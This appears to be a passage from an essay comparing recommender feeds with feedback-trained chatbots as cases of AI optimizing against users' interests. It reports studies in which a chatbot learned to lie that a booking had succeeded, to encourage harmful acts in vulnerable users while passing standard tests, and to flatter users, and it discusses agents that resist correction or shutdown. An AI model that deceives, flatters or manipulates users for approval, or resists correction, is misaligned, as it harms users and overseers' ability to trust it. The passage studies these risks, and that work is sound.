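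Other systems help to show which features matter most. Weather forecasts reach billions of people without doing them much harm, so wide deployment doesn't cause harm by itself, though it multiplies harm from other causes. Web search is a closer comparison, because search engines also rank material for billions of people, learn from their clicks and earn money from adverts. But search engineers have often counted it a success when someone clicks on a result and doesn't come back, while many feeds score higher for each extra minute people spend on them. Few people complain that they can't stop searching, so acting on people and learning from their reactions don't seem to be enough to cause compulsive use.

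A narrow optimizer can cause harm even when its objective matches what its owner wants. Trivedi and colleagues cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to charge more than a competitive market would allow, without communicating with each other. The software earned the sellers the profit they wanted by making their customers pay more. The important mismatch is between the objective and the interests of the people the system acts on.

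Judging by these few cases, the risk is greatest when a system's score can rise while the people it affects are harmed, and its owner profits when the score rises. A system that learns from its own effects can more easily find ways to raise the score, and wide deployment increases the number of people harmed. A recommender feed has all of these features, while AlphaFold has almost none.

### The company as the optimizer

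If the owner's profit matters this much, the company may be the real optimizer. Interrupted Thoughts, a newsletter on technology policy, argues that humans are the agents behind algorithms, because people build them, grant them power and disguise bad policy by treating them as objective. Vendrov and Nixon, who hoped to draw technical lessons from recommenders, also counted thousands of engineers as part of the optimization.

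The record largely supports this objection. A failure of control happens when the people in charge want a system to behave differently but can't make it do so, whereas in a failure of incentives they could change it but prefer not to. Companies have changed their feeds many times when they wanted to, as Facebook did with its 63 emergency measures around the 2020 election. But the Wall Street Journal reported that when Facebook's researchers proposed ways to make its 2018 formula reward less outrage, Mark Zuckerberg resisted some of them because they might reduce engagement. And when Meta's own study of people who stopped using Facebook found signs of harm, the company ended the study. In these cases managers knew about a problem, or had reason to suspect one, and had the power to act.

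Advertisers are less clearly to blame. They pay for attention, but many don't want their brands to appear beside hateful content, and in July 2020 more than a thousand of them joined a boycott of Facebook.

Commercial incentives don't explain all of the harm. Brady and his colleagues sold no adverts when they built an engagement ranker on Bluesky, but it still showed people more toxic posts than a chronological feed did. The objective can therefore make a feed more toxic without a commercial motive, although the effects on the participants were weak. Facebook's 2018 change also began as a failure to specify the right goal. It became a failure of incentives when managers learned of the problem and put engagement ahead of some of the remedies.

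A supporter of the argument can also accept the objection but deny that it is reassuring. Every commercial AI system has an owner, and restricting the system to one task does not change what the owner profits from. Aguirre says that corporations pursuing profit acquire political power, become secretive and undermine research showing that their actions are harmful. A narrow system owned by such a company may be more dangerous than a broader one whose owner has no reason to misuse it.

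It is reasonable to blame incentives for most of the damage, but doing so changes the lesson. The remedies would then be liability, outside audits and different ways of making money, and we could have learned the same thing from the history of tobacco. Recommenders would show only that making AI narrow doesn't solve an old problem, which is a weaker conclusion than that narrow AI has a dangerous tendency of its own.

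### Software that does not plan

Rohin Shah doubts the comparison with advanced AI for a more technical reason. He thinks the core of the alignment problem is systems that act deliberately and make plans in situations nobody has seen before. Recommenders don't do this, so he expects work on them to teach researchers little about aligning more capable systems.

Vendrov and Nixon thought the two problems overlapped more, but they worried that people who got used to well-behaved recommenders might trust AI too much, and that the methods that worked on recommenders might fail on systems above some level of capability.

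Shah's description fits the best-documented feed, which estimates a user's responses to one post at a time. But Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender, which did no deliberate planning, learned a three-stage strategy for polarizing users. Training can evidently produce behaviour that looks like a plan. Such a learned strategy works in conditions similar to those of its training, whereas a system that plans can look for another strategy when someone blocks the first. It may also treat an engineer's correction as one more obstacle.

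Aguirre expects highly competent agents to seek power and resist being shut down, because both help with almost any goal. There is no public evidence that feeds do either. When X increases the penalty for posts that users reject, the software reorders the feed. Recommenders are useful evidence of what a bad objective can do while people can still correct it, but they tell us almost nothing about systems that try to prevent correction, which is the danger many proposals for narrow AI are meant to avoid.

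### Turning a feed off

A feed's design is easier to reverse than its effects. X's users can choose a chronological feed, and a company can usually restore an earlier ranking model quickly if a new one goes wrong. But some effects remain after the feed changes. For example, people who leave X's ranked feed keep following accounts they found through it, and no one can undo a killing that a feed helped to provoke.

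A whole society may also find it hard to leave a system that any individual could switch off. Trivedi and colleagues describe how habits, infrastructure and the presence of other users can lock people into a bad arrangement. The students who would have paid for everyone to quit TikTok were locked in this way. Aguirre lists social media, oil companies and capitalism among the things that nobody can simply turn off.

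The comparison blurs the difference between a system that is expensive to turn off and one that its owners can't turn off. Meta could turn off ranking if it were willing to lose money. The 2020 experiment gives a rough idea of the cost, since chronological feeds cut time on Facebook by about a fifth and time on Instagram by about a tenth. The owners of an AI system that had escaped human control couldn't stop it whatever they were willing to sacrifice, so social media is a precedent only for systems that are expensive to turn off.

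### Chatbots trained on approval

Another way to find out whether narrowness matters is to give a general system a similar objective. Chatbots provide a rough test, because they can discuss almost anything and companies train some of them partly on users' reactions.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the chatbot to give more of the kinds of replies these users liked, then collected new conversations and repeated the process. The table shows what the chatbot learned in four settings.

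| Setting | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful desire | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip | No mention of a booking error | To lie that the booking had succeeded, or steer the user away from making it |
| Advice on a harmful act | A pleasant experience after the user did it | To leave out the drawbacks |
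| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly with even extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. The third setting resembles the hook in the two-state example from the discussion of preference shifts. The chatbot earned better ratings later in the conversation by persuading a user to do something harmful. Its training conversations had only two steps, so a short horizon offered little protection. Training over as many as ten steps did not make the chatbot noticeably worse, but Williams and colleagues attribute this to unstable training.

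The researchers also set up the simulated therapy users so that only 2% would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize those users from details about them and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between this chatbot and the original.

Attempts to fix the problem sometimes backfired. Adding examples of safe behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of their trips instead.

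The users were simulated, and the researchers deliberately chose settings in which they expected harmful behaviour to be rewarded. They call the third setting unrealistic. Like the recommender simulations, the experiment shows what training can produce, but not how often this happens in real products.

A milder version soon happened in a real product. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with and flatter users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another reward that had been limiting sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some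 testers had found the model slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because A/B tests were positive. In a statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

This is the same outer loop that engineers run on feeds, and it has the same weakness. OpenAI gave more weight to a measure of users' immediate reactions than to the doubts of people who had tried the product. This was a failure of specification, but OpenAI kept control and began to withdraw the update after three days. It could act quickly because the flattery was obvious enough for users to complain.

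Less obvious flattery can also affect people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models' answers cleared the writer of fault in 51% of cases on average.

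In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one designed not to flatter. Those who used the sycophantic one rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also thought its answers were better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that optimized for ratings or return visits would therefore choose the chatbot that made people less inclined to apologize. However, the experiment only measured intentions immediately after the conversation. Nobody heard the other side of the conflicts either, so some participants may have been right not to apologize.

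Research suggests that the effects can build up. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found that people who repeatedly discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic AI came to find their close relationships more effort and less rewarding. But users can notice the flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that many people who discussed ChatGPT's flattery considered it irritating rather than harmful, and only about 1.4% of the discussion concerned addiction. These people may be the ones it affects least, since they had noticed it.

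Chatbots are far more general than feeds, but both have similar problems when companies reward them for pleasing users. This suggests that the objective matters more than narrowness. But narrowness still limits how a system can pursue its objective. A feed can only choose from posts that other people have written, while a chatbot can write the sentence that a particular person most wants to hear, and can lie about what it has done. If two systems had equally bad objectives and equally large audiences, the narrower one would probably be safer.

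### Detecting harm from other systems

Biologists can check AlphaFold's predictions against measured protein structures. Since 1994, teams in a regular competition have predicted the shapes of proteins that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Nobody has a comparable way to check how a feed affects a country. After years of dispute and several large experiments, researchers still disagree about whether ranking content in feeds has harmed society as a whole.

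The dispute over chatbots has begun to follow the same course. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes a four-week randomized trial in which the experimental conditions made no significant difference, but people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it. As with teenagers and Instagram, loneliness could be a cause or a result of heavy use. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) draws on 185 real-world reports. Such reports are a good reason to investigate, but they can't establish how common the harm is or how many of the people they describe would have become ill anyway.

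Trivedi and colleagues warn against waiting for proof, citing the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that by the time a technology's consequences are undeniable, the technology is too entrenched to correct easily. The warning is reasonable, but they overstate their main example. They write that recommenders have "measurably increased polarization", whereas the largest trials of ranked against chronological feeds found no measurable effect on hostility between parties. Shah's answer to uncertainty is to gather more information, which is compatible with their warning if companies do so before everyone has the new system.

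One way to do this is to keep a random 1% of users on the old version for a year. On a service with 100 million users, that is a million people. If a tenth of them and an equal number of people on the new version answered a survey, a difference of 0.009 standard deviations would be about twice its standard error. That difference is a third of the effect that the Prosocial Ranking Challenge found.

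Such a trial could also detect harm to a small minority of users that average scores would hide. In Williams's 2% case, a chatbot that gave harmful advice in 80% of its conversations with vulnerable users would do so in only 1.6% of all its conversations. Suppose that one user in 10,000 normally has a psychiatric emergency each year, and that a new chatbot raises the rate by half. With a million people on each version and access to their medical records, researchers would expect about 100 emergencies in one group and 150 in the other over a year. That difference is about three times its standard error, but a survey of a few thousand people would almost certainly miss it.

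X's published code already includes a tool for experiments of this kind. Such a trial would still miss effects that spread between users, because people on the old version would interact with people on the new one. Trivedi and colleagues recommend testing systems before release on simulated people and institutions that adapt to them. That could reveal some of these effects, but only if the simulations behave like real societies, and researchers have not yet built simulations that do.

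Companies could also preserve their old systems so that researchers can test them. Researchers lost that chance with YouTube's recommender from before 2019. If companies kept each major model and a record of its recommendations, researchers could at least check what it had promoted and to whom.
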